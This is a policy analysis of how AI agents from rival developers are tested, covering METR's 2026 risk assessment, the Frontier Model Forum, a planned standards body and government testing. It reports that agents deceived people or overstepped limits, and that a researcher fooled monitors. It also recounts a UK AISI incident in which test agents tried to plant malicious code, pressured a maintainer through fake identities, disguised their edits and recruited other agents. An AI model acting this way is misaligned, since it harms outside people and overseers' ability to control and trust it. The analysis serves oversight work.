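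METR organised the evidence much as a detective would, by means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it examined under each.

To assess the agents' means, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could finish some software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

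To assess agents' motives, METR collected real incidents from companies' public and private reports, including cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

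To assess opportunity, METR looked at whether the companies would notice a model misbehaving. The researcher at Anthropic, playing a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher had planned the attack in private notes. If the monitors had been able to read those notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attack almost immediately. METR inferred that it would have been very hard for the models of the time to get past the monitors in the same way.

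METR concluded that, in February and March 2026, agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

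METR gave little weight to tests of models' tendencies in invented scenarios, which had made up most of the 2025 exchange. It preferred to study what agents had done in real work. This makes sense when models often suspect they are being tested, and it would be a good way to study interaction failures too. The evidence would be harder to collect, though, because no single company has the whole record.

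### What METR published and what it kept private

METR wrote a private report for each company and a shared public one, which came out in May. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no other editorial control, so it could not remove the conclusions METR had drawn from evidence it withheld.

This arrangement suits competitors because each can show its secrets to METR without showing them to the other three. METR's internal rules add some protection. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a non-public model's capabilities, the schedule for evaluating it, or even which developer METR is working with, and they discuss it under a code name.

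The companies also depended little on one another. Judging by the published design, METR could have completed its work on three developers if the fourth had dropped out, and the findings about each would have been almost as useful. In the terms of the earlier game, taking part was worthwhile even for a company with little confidence in the others. A joint interaction test lacks that advantage, because if a developer withdraws its agent, the test loses every pairing that includes it.

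METR's credibility matters a great deal here because the public can't see the evidence and has to trust METR's account of it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remained about the science and the evaluators' independence. METR says on its website that the companies have given it access to their models and free use of them for research.

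The same website lists Amazon as a fifth partner in METR's pilot risk assessments, along with separate work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR continued this kind of work in autumn 2026 with an assessment of Anthropic alone. Government testers have also had early access to models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, describes how the UK's institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

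### A second exchange that fell through

OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other's models again, as The Information first reported in September 2026 in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the companies had begun drawing up a contract before they abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a summary of The Information's reporting from the podcast The AI Daily Brief.

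Ehsan suggests that the new deal may have failed because each company would have shown its closest rival where its models break, and because the rival could have used the answers for distillation. These are reasonable guesses, but both concerns also applied in 2025, when the companies went ahead. They would explain the failure better if the new deal involved deeper access or unreleased models.

Elon Musk, who proposed similar cross-testing at a conference, argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. He saw this as an advantage, since the threat would make companies take warnings seriously. Ehsan expects liability to make voluntary cross-testing unstable, because companies that join collect written warnings that a plaintiff can later use, and they can avoid this by staying out.

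Suppose B warns A in March that A's new agent pays any invoice containing a certain phrase, and A releases the agent in April without fixing the flaw. A customer who loses money could use the warning to show that A knew. But A's own testers may well have reported the same flaw internally, and a court can usually order A to produce that report too. The difference is that A can't quietly lose B's warning, which should worry a company that expects to ignore warnings more than one that expects to act on them.

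The argument also applies mainly to unreleased models. In 2025 the companies received the warnings after releasing their models, so they could not be accused of launching despite them. A developer might therefore willingly repeat the 2025 exchange but refuse to let a rival test its next model before release.

Ehsan also objects that two leading companies could end up certifying each other's products, which would hurt smaller competitors without improving safety much. Publishing the tests and the bad results, as both companies largely did in 2025, is decent protection against this.

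### Testing rivals without asking them

Developers have also kept testing rivals' models on their own. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations that summer on its own models and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, looking for agents that turn against the people they work for. It warned that scenarios tuned to particular models can skew comparisons, as OpenAI had a year earlier. Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments for other models, so outsiders can run similar tests.

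The 2025 exchange was unusual because each developer relaxed its safeguards for the other and agreed to make the results public, and testing of this kind lacks those features.

News searches on 6 December 2026 found no later completed exchange between two developers. The searches did not cover system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with new models) or research preprints, and they did not specifically look for joint interaction tests, so they can't rule one out. None of the exercises described here put unreleased agents from rival developers into the same test.

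| Exercise | Parties | Release status | Access | Did the test measure interaction between rivals' agents? | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Already public | Public API for Claude, with some outside safeguards relaxed on both sides | No | Both companies' findings, with examples |
| Abandoned exchange, reported in September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Unknown | Never settled, as far as is known | No test took place | Press reports only |
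| Anthropic's simulations, summer 2026 | Anthropic alone, on its own and five rivals' models | Rivals' models already available | No special arrangement reported | No | Anthropic's findings |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | METR with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models | Models, written reasoning and private company information | No | A shared public report, with separate private reports for the companies |

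METR's pilot comes closest to what a joint interaction test would need. For a few weeks, METR had access to the internal models of four rival developers, so it is evidently possible to find a host that all four will trust. However, they trusted METR to study each developer's models separately. Connecting Google's agent to OpenAI's would need new permission from both companies, and at least a few METR researchers would have to know about both models at once, which METR's rules are designed to keep rare.

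## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned industry standards body

Google and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which could help arrange a test between their agents. They launched it with Anthropic and Microsoft in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In September 2026, journalists reported that three of these six companies were planning a second organisation to set safety standards for the industry. Neither organisation is known to have run a joint test of interacting agents.

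### Who runs the Forum and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit taxed as a business association under US law. The Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: identifying good safety practice and supporting the development of standards, advancing safety research, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum does not lobby. Members' fees fund it, and a board of members' representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole.

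At least four of the six board members named in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) held policy jobs at their companies, such as head of national security policy at OpenAI. The Forum's revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. This pays for a small staff who mostly bring specialists together and write up what they agree on. The Forum's groups work on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the written policies that companies use to manage severe dangers. By March 2026 the Forum had added nuclear risks.

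To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer less than a year behind the leaders can therefore meet the definition, so the Forum could have more than six members. But xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are not members, and a small firm that builds agents on another company's model would probably not qualify.

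The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a research fund that its four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up in late 2023. The fund grew to $12 million, and its first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The Meridian Institute, which ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. That November, the Forum awarded a further $5.2 million to 11 projects. It plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

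### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share certain safety information with one another. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what they could exchange and which legal protections they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Before that, it had simply alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several ways to get round a model's safeguards and when OpenAI published reports on misuse.

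The fullest public account of the agreement is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members may share information of three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's systems or manipulate its models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own

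Suppose company A finds that its agent pays any invoice containing a certain phrase. The agreement covers this flaw because it is a vulnerability, but sharing is voluntary, so A decides whether to report it. If A does, the Forum passes the information to the people at the other companies who work on such problems. Company B can then check its own agent for the flaw, because evaluation is one of nine permitted uses. B can also create training examples to correct it, since the agreement allows this for known safety gaps. B can't use the information to improve its product in other ways or to plan its prices.

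Participants in a joint interaction test would need similar permission to retrain their agents on the test records. The Forum's members have already agreed to something close to it.

It is unclear what happens if a member breaks the rules. The Forum describes legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law, but its published accounts mention no audit of how members use what they receive, no penalty for misuse, and no minimum contribution. A company could in principle read everything the others share without contributing anything, although in a group of six the others would presumably notice.

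The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also drew on these exchanges to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. Three members reportedly share signs of distillation through the Forum. By May, the Forum was reporting "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. That is encouraging but hard to check, because the Forum gave no figures and described no flaws that companies had fixed as a result.

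Only Forum members could take part at first. The Forum intends to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers and is exploring exchanges with governments. It also warns against automatically requiring companies to report a problem to a regulator once they have shared it, because they would then share less. This advice obviously serves companies' interests, but it makes sense for joint tests. If each failure in a mock shop counted as a reportable incident, developers would have good reason to avoid difficult scenarios.

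The agreement would cover some results of a joint interaction test, such as two agents carrying out a cyberattack together, which shows a capability of concern. An agent that ships a machine because it misreads "authorised" might count as having a weakness that compromises its intended function, but the Forum means the agreement for the most serious risks of frontier AI, which do not include a mistaken delivery. Two purchasing agents that quietly divide an auction fit the agreement even less well. The agreement also covers only information and gives no member the right to connect its agent to another's, so a joint test would need a further contract.

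### A common vocabulary for safety tests

Safety test results are hard to compare if companies mean different things by a safety test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in December 2024, sorts such tests by method and by objective.

It describes three methods. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that anyone can repeat and score the same way. Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws, often by people acting as attackers. A controlled trial compares how well one group of people performs with an AI system and another performs without it.

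The objectives matter more for comparisons. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most harm a model could help with before its developer adds safeguards, using whatever tools would reveal it. A safeguard evaluation measures what harm remains possible with the safeguards on. Uplift studies use controlled trials to measure how much a model adds to what people could do without it.

Suppose company A reports that its agent helped with 40 of 100 dangerous requests, while company B reports 5. If A ran a maximal capability evaluation and B ran a safeguard evaluation, these numbers don't show which agent is safer. A's safeguards might block all 40, and B's agent might have helped with 60 before B added safeguards. A test can also easily fall between the two categories, as happened in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its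 own models so that the other could test them, but the models kept their trained tendency to refuse.

The taxonomy also advises developers to repeat a safeguard evaluation when they train the model further, change its safeguards, give it a new tool or build it into a larger system. It deals with one model or system at a time and does not list putting an agent into a market with a rival's agents, though that seems a natural addition.

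Its categories would still be useful, with some adaptation, to an organisation hosting joint tests. Two agents have four possible combinations of safeguards on and off, so a report must state which one the host used. For everyday shopping, the natural choice is to leave both sets on. The nearest equivalent of a maximal capability evaluation would be to tell both agents to divide an auction between them and see whether they can. The logic of an uplift study also applies well to joint tests. The host could run A's buying agent 300 times each against B's shop agent and one built by A. If customers get machines they never ordered in 30 of the runs with B's agent and 6 of the runs with A's, bringing in B's agent has raised the rate from 2 to 10 per cent.

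The taxonomy is best understood as a guide to what a test report should state. It does not set the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rules or the pass mark, so two companies could both follow it and still produce results that nobody can compare.

### What the Forum has published on interacting agents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports through July 2026. None of their titles concerns agents from several developers acting together.

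The closest is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (June 2026). It discusses systems of many agents, mostly as layers of sub-agents that divide up one job. It notes that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another, and that agents working in parallel produce too much for a person to review piece by piece. It also calls for standard tests of whether agents are reliable when nobody is attacking them; the washing machine mix-up is a failure of that kind.

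The brief gives merchants and websites a part in agent security, because they may be able to detect how much authority a visiting agent has. In the washing machine sale, the shop could ask for separate confirmation that the customer wants to order, instead of relying on its agent's reading of one field. But the brief reports no experiment on whether shops can do this well, and it barely covers what to do when two developers' agents interpret the same signal differently.

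The Forum also raised the subject with the American government in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), written in March for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It recommended research and guidance on interaction between agents. It gave the topic a single sentence, noting that such interaction brings new risks as well as opportunities for defenders. Elsewhere in the response, it pointed out gaps in guidance on how systems of agents should interact securely.

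Two of the 11 projects in the AI Safety Fund's second round deal with groups of agents, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Institute for Decentralized AI is developing ways to oversee networks of agents, and the University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate agents' behaviour. Both could produce methods for a joint test, but neither project's title mentions unreleased agents or cooperation between developers.

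A larger effort exists outside the Forum. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* announces funding for research on the risks of agents that different parties deploy in shared digital systems. Google DeepMind, a Forum member, is helping to pay for this research.

### What a joint test would ask of the Forum

| Task | What the Forum does now | What a joint interaction test needs as well |
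|---|---|---|
| Convening | Brings together specialists from six large developers | Deployers, and developers outside the Forum |
| Confidentiality | Provides a protected channel for safety information | A way to keep agents and launch dates hidden from other members |
| Common methods | Publishes definitions and summaries of good practice | Agreed scenarios, roles, numbers of runs and scores |
| Hosting | Nothing reported | A test environment and engineers to run it |
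| Publishing | Issues general guidance and brief updates | Findings about particular members' agents |
| Acting on a bad result | Considers safety reviews when companies apply to join | Checks on whether a developer has repaired its agent |

The Forum's main strength is its ability to bring companies together. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which are all members. Tests among its current members could therefore cover the most common pairings. Meserole could also ease the assurance problem by collecting a private promise from each company to join if the others do.

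The Forum's confidentiality system was built to help members learn from one another, whereas the host of a joint test has to limit what they learn. For example, Forum staff might know that Anthropic's next agent will be ready in March while working for an organisation whose board includes employees of OpenAI and Google. Internal rules could keep the date from the board, much as METR restricts what its own staff know about each developer, but a company might still reasonably prefer a host that its competitors don't oversee.

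Writing common methods would modestly extend the Forum's existing work. It could publish a shared definition of "authorised", a standard mock shop, and a form for reporting which safeguards were on. None of this requires access to an unreleased model.

Hosting the tests would strain the Forum's budget. In the earlier example of 18 agents, testing every cross-company pair 300 times took 40,500 runs for one scenario. If each run cost $5 in computing, ten scenarios would cost about $2 million, or two-thirds of the Forum's 2025 revenue. The Forum could avoid most of that expense if members ran their own agents on their own servers. It would still need engineers to build the environment and investigate failures, and nothing in its published work indicates that it has such a team.

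The Forum could recruit the companies and draft the contract, then leave the testing to an independent evaluator such as METR, which has already handled four members' internal models. The evaluator would keep the launch dates and decide what to conclude.

The Forum's dependence on its members becomes a real problem when it publishes results. Suppose a test finds that one member's agent causes most of the failures. The staff who write the report answer to a board on which that company has a seat, and its fees help pay their salaries. They might still report the finding plainly, but readers would have trouble telling an honest report of good results from a softened report of bad ones, so they would trust even good results less.

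The Forum's work on biology is a useful starting point. In March 2025 it proposed three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests: public, shared only with trusted experts, and kept private by the company. A similar scheme for joint tests could make the definition of "authorised" public at once and withhold the phrase that makes an agent pay false invoices. Someone other than the company whose agent failed should decide which level applies.

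The Forum has even less ability to make a member act on a bad result. The membership terms it published in 2024 required companies to show that they had safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, but left that decision to each company. The Forum could expel a member, but if all six members paid equal fees, it would lose $500,000 of its $3 million a year. Expulsion would also remove the agent that most needed testing. An agreement among members to hold back every failing agent could conflict with competition law.

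### A separate standards body

The second organisation began as a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the United States to create a body that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. Deutscher (2026) reported the proposal in July in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*. Hassabis modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

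According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were discussing an industry standards body before Dario Amodei's 12 September essay calling on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on Hassabis's idea.

The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that by late September the companies had decided to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

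*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the planned body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The working group had considered several well-known people as chief executive but had not announced a choice. The body's rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of independent auditors. The reports on the plan do not explain how the body would enforce these rules.

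The comparison with FINRA is weak without enforcement. Most American stockbrokers that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or bar them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Like FINRA, the planned AI body would be funded by its industry and write rules, but it would have no supervisor and membership would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

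All three reported tasks could still help with failures between agents. A testing standard could require developers to test each new agent with the most widely used agents already on sale, and certified auditors could host the tests. Incident reports might be the most useful, because each company sees only its own half of an exchange. If A and B both reported the mistaken washing machine order under the same transaction number, the body could compare the reports and find the field that the agents had read differently. However, the September reports do not mention interaction between agents, and a body that sets standards for models might consider them one at a time, as nearly everyone else has.

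It is unclear how the new body would divide the work with the Forum. The new body's three founders make up half of the Forum's members, and supporting standards is already one of the Forum's tasks. The Forum could sensibly continue collecting good practice and sharing information about vulnerabilities while the new body turned some of that practice into requirements. The companies could also end up paying for two organisations with overlapping experts, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would have to decide whether to accept standards from a body they had not helped to plan.

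Five days after the private plan was reported, the White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies that included independent audits and a ten-person oversight board, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord may have reduced the need for a private authority or changed its role. News searches covering October to December 2026 found no later report on the planned body. The companies may still plan to launch it in early 2027, or they may have dropped it.

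### When the largest companies write the rules

The main objection to both organisations is that the leading developers would write rules for their competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). He accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea.

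The usual worry is that testing has a fixed cost, which is hardest for small companies to afford. Large companies can therefore sincerely support a strict test and still benefit from the burden it puts on their smaller rivals.

Interaction tests can also be unfair to newcomers. When a newcomer's agent and an established company's agent misunderstand each other, there may be no fact about which one is wrong, so somebody has to choose a convention. If new agents must work with those already on the market, every mismatch is the newcomer's fault by definition, and the established companies never have to change anything.

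The best reply is that nobody can test an unreleased agent without its developer's consent, so a body that excluded the leading developers might be independent but have nothing to test. Those developers also employ many of the people who understand the agents. Hassabis argued that a testing body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for first-rate specialists and a lot of computing power. The Forum's $3 million a year suggests that he is right about the money, at least if members' fees stay near their current level.

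But this reply only shows that the large developers have to take part, not that they should set the pass mark or decide what to publish. In METR's pilot, the developers supplied access without controlling the conclusions. The planned body could similarly let developers advise on methods but leave the decisions to a board with a majority of outsiders, including small developers and the shops and banks that use agents. It could set fees in proportion to revenue and require companies to commit to them for several years, so that none could threaten to stop paying after a bad result. It could also apply each compatibility test in both directions, asking the established agent's developer to change it when that is the easier fix.

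Self-governance is least convincing for failures that benefit the industry's customers, such as collusion between sellers' agents. The Forum concentrates on biological, nuclear and cyber dangers, and shoppers have no seat on its board, so its members would have to be unusually public-spirited to fund a search for collusion among their own agents.

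## What governments can add

A government has more reason than an industry body to look for collusion among sellers' agents, because it answers to the shoppers who overpay. It can also make a reluctant company take part in a test, and it can prosecute an official who leaks the results. Reid and colleagues point policymakers to coordination gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, though they don't recommend a way to close them.

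Governments could host joint interaction tests, keep several companies' secrets, agree on common methods, and require companies to take part. They already do some of this for single models.

### Who writes a test and who runs it

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways to develop a safety test. An AI safety institute can do all the work itself, which protects sensitive information and keeps the work independent of AI companies but costs a lot. It can contract outside experts, which brings in knowledge it lacks but takes coordination. Institutes or companies can give grants to independent groups, which encourages experimentation but gives officials less control over quality. Or AI companies can write the tests themselves. They have plenty of expertise but also an interest in their own models passing.

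To choose among these, Thurnherr and colleagues first ask who can do the work, then which of them should. Ability depends on expertise, money, access to the model and, for some subjects, security clearance. The choice among those who are able depends on speed, independence, and whether an outsider could tell if the test didn't work. For example, they would have institutes write tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, because this could require classified material and deep access to the model. To test whether a model helps people with information that is already public, they would fund several outside groups and perhaps require companies to write some tests too.

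The best organisation to write a joint test may not be the best one to run it. A university could use a grant to write a test set in a mock shop where an agent might misread "authorised", because this needs no classified material or unreleased model. Running the test before release requires unreleased agents from at least two rivals, which are what companies most want to protect, so a government institute, or an evaluator it vouches for, is a better choice to run it. If the test is about whether two agents can carry out a cyberattack by dividing the steps between them, the institute should probably write it as well, since realistic targets may involve the institute's own secrets.

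Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that institutes act as brokers, negotiating access to models on behalf of independent evaluators. The evaluators would then depend less on the companies they evaluate, and officials would see what the contracts allow. A broker is even more useful when several companies have to agree to the same test. Six developers would need 15 contracts to cover every pair, but only six if each signed with an institute instead. But all the testing would then depend on the institute, and Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a cut in public spending could make it a "single point of failure".

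### How institutes get unreleased models

Shortly before OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested it. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from the US standards agency NIST, explains that each institute ran its own tests of hacking, biology and software skills, and that they gave OpenAI their findings before the release. Specialists from other agencies, including the National Security Agency, helped with the American tests.

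On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent and the best comparison model 35 per cent. On the UK institute's beginner-level challenges, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 46 per cent. The comparison models included two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the institutes measured one company's unreleased model alongside a rival's products. They tested each model separately and did not examine how the models interacted.

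The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they had to adapt the software around it. A joint test of unfinished agents would have the same problem. If an early version of company B's shop agent ships a machine that nobody ordered, the host has to work out whether the agent misread "authorised" or just filled in a form incorrectly, an error that B will fix before launch.

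Institutes still depend on companies' consent for this access. Shepparton News, an Australian newspaper, reported that major laboratories give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advanced models under voluntary agreements. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An institute that wants access to future models has a reason to soften its criticism of current ones. METR acknowledges a similar risk, that criticising redactions could affect its access.

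An institute with several such agreements already keeps each developer's secrets from its rivals. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in one exercise, including Anthropic and OpenAI models in configurations the companies did not sell. It therefore had much of the access that a joint test requires, but permission to test a model may not include permission to connect it to a competitor's.

Governments do leak information, which is the usual objection to involving them, but officials who leak face stronger penalties than most contractors do. In the US, for instance, it is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets they learn at work. Theft by foreign spies is a more serious worry, but the host can avoid holding copies of the agents by connecting them remotely, as in the earlier hosting designs.

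### The American testing framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models before release. They finished it by the August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and that the framework is supposed to set rules on confidentiality, insider threats, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) adds that the government would store the models in high-security environments, limit employees' access and keep detailed logs of who used them.

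An organisation hosting joint tests would need many of the same things, including time with the models before release. In the earlier scheduling example, each developer released a model every 13 weeks and a joint test took two weeks. If each developer also gave the government its model for the 30 days before release, two developers' review periods would overlap by at least two weeks about 35 per cent of the time. Officials would know when this happened, without either company telling the other its launch date.

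However, the framework has a much narrower purpose. Its tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026), and press accounts of its contents don't mention agents from different companies. It covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and will probably leave out companies with less advanced systems. The NSA director decides which models qualify (Fortune, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026), and the threshold is classified.

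The White House decided not to publish the framework, even though the June order does not classify it. An official told Axios that being unclassified did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to produce key documents anyway.

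Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the rules for handling companies' models is much harder to justify. Knowing who may use a stored model doesn't help anyone pass a hacking test, and METR publishes its own confidentiality rules without apparent trouble. The framework also gives unnamed "trusted partners" early access to some models. Before putting its next agent into a joint test under such a framework, company A would want to know whether company B was one of those partners.

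Large companies at least know what the framework contains. Companies that the White House didn't invite to its August meetings have had to guess, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that these included most open-source developers. A start-up can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know whether its model qualifies or what the review involves.

Secrecy also makes political favouritism harder to detect. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Protect Democracy accuses the administration of pitting companies against one another for favourable treatment and of retaliating against AI companies that refused certain uses of their technology. Protect Democracy is suing the government and has every reason to put this strongly, but its account isn't the only cause for concern. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), citing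 unnamed sources, reported in November that staff at the federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is meant to be independent.

In a joint test, a biased official could easily please a politician by choosing which developer must change its agent, and the choice would still look technical. Two institutes could reduce this risk by running the same pair of agents separately and publishing both decisions, with reasons. When two governments tested o1, each used its own methods, so either could have noticed if the other had reached a strange conclusion.

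### What went wrong in a British test

Whoever hosts a test has to control what the agents do, and AISI found this difficult in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published the following month, describes a routine exercise in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to test the models' full capabilities.

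On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. They then found that agents in 10 runs had taken 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, some as early as 25 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

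| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are a poor guide to how the companies' models compare, because most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. AISI's mistakes also contributed to the agents' behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told them to leave the public alone because it had not thought this necessary.

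AISI had meant to test each agent separately, but one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI's summary does not identify the models behind the later agents, so it is unclear whether this was cooperation between rival companies' agents.

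Contact of this kind can also make the statistics of a joint test unreliable. If runs are independent, a failure that occurs once in a hundred runs has about a 5 per cent chance of going unseen in 300 runs. But suppose an agent in the fiftieth run leaves behind an account and a working trick, and every later agent copies the trick. The host then has little more than 50 independent runs, and the chance of missing the failure rises to about 61 per cent. A host should therefore wipe the environment after each run and make sure that agents can't leave messages outside it.

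AISI has said that it will restrict internet access unless a tester can justify it, check that each task is solvable by the intended route, and watch evaluations as they run. In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

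Agents in a mock shop would have less reason to misbehave than agents in an almost impossible hacking challenge, and their safeguards would normally be on. But a joint test needs many more runs. The earlier example of 18 agents took 40,500 runs for a single scenario. If agents took unsanctioned actions a hundred times less often than in AISI's exercise, it would still happen in about 33 runs. Some of those actions could target the other participants. An agent that broke into the host's records might find a competitor's private instructions, so the host should keep each company's material on separate machines.

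The participants also need to settle who pays if an agent harms an outsider during a test. The agent's developer could reasonably say that the agent was safe until the host switched off the filters. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes could temporarily take on liability for independent groups that develop tests, and the same offer might persuade developers to lend their agents.

AISI had been testing unreleased models since at least 2024, so its lapse doesn't suggest that a newer institute would do better. In the US, expertise around the testing centre seems to be thinning. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had lent specialists to the o1 tests, later lost so many staff that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat information with, according to an industry source in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*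 (2026). Government Executive (2026) reported departures and low morale at the White House cyber office. Neither report is about CAISI itself, but an institute that has to borrow experts from other agencies has fewer to draw on when those agencies lose staff.

AISI's openness is a point in its favour. It publicly reported the incident within about a week, admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access, and planned an independent review by METR. Developers can judge the risks of working with AISI better than they could with a host that never reported a mistake, though they may find such openness unnerving.

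### Common methods across countries

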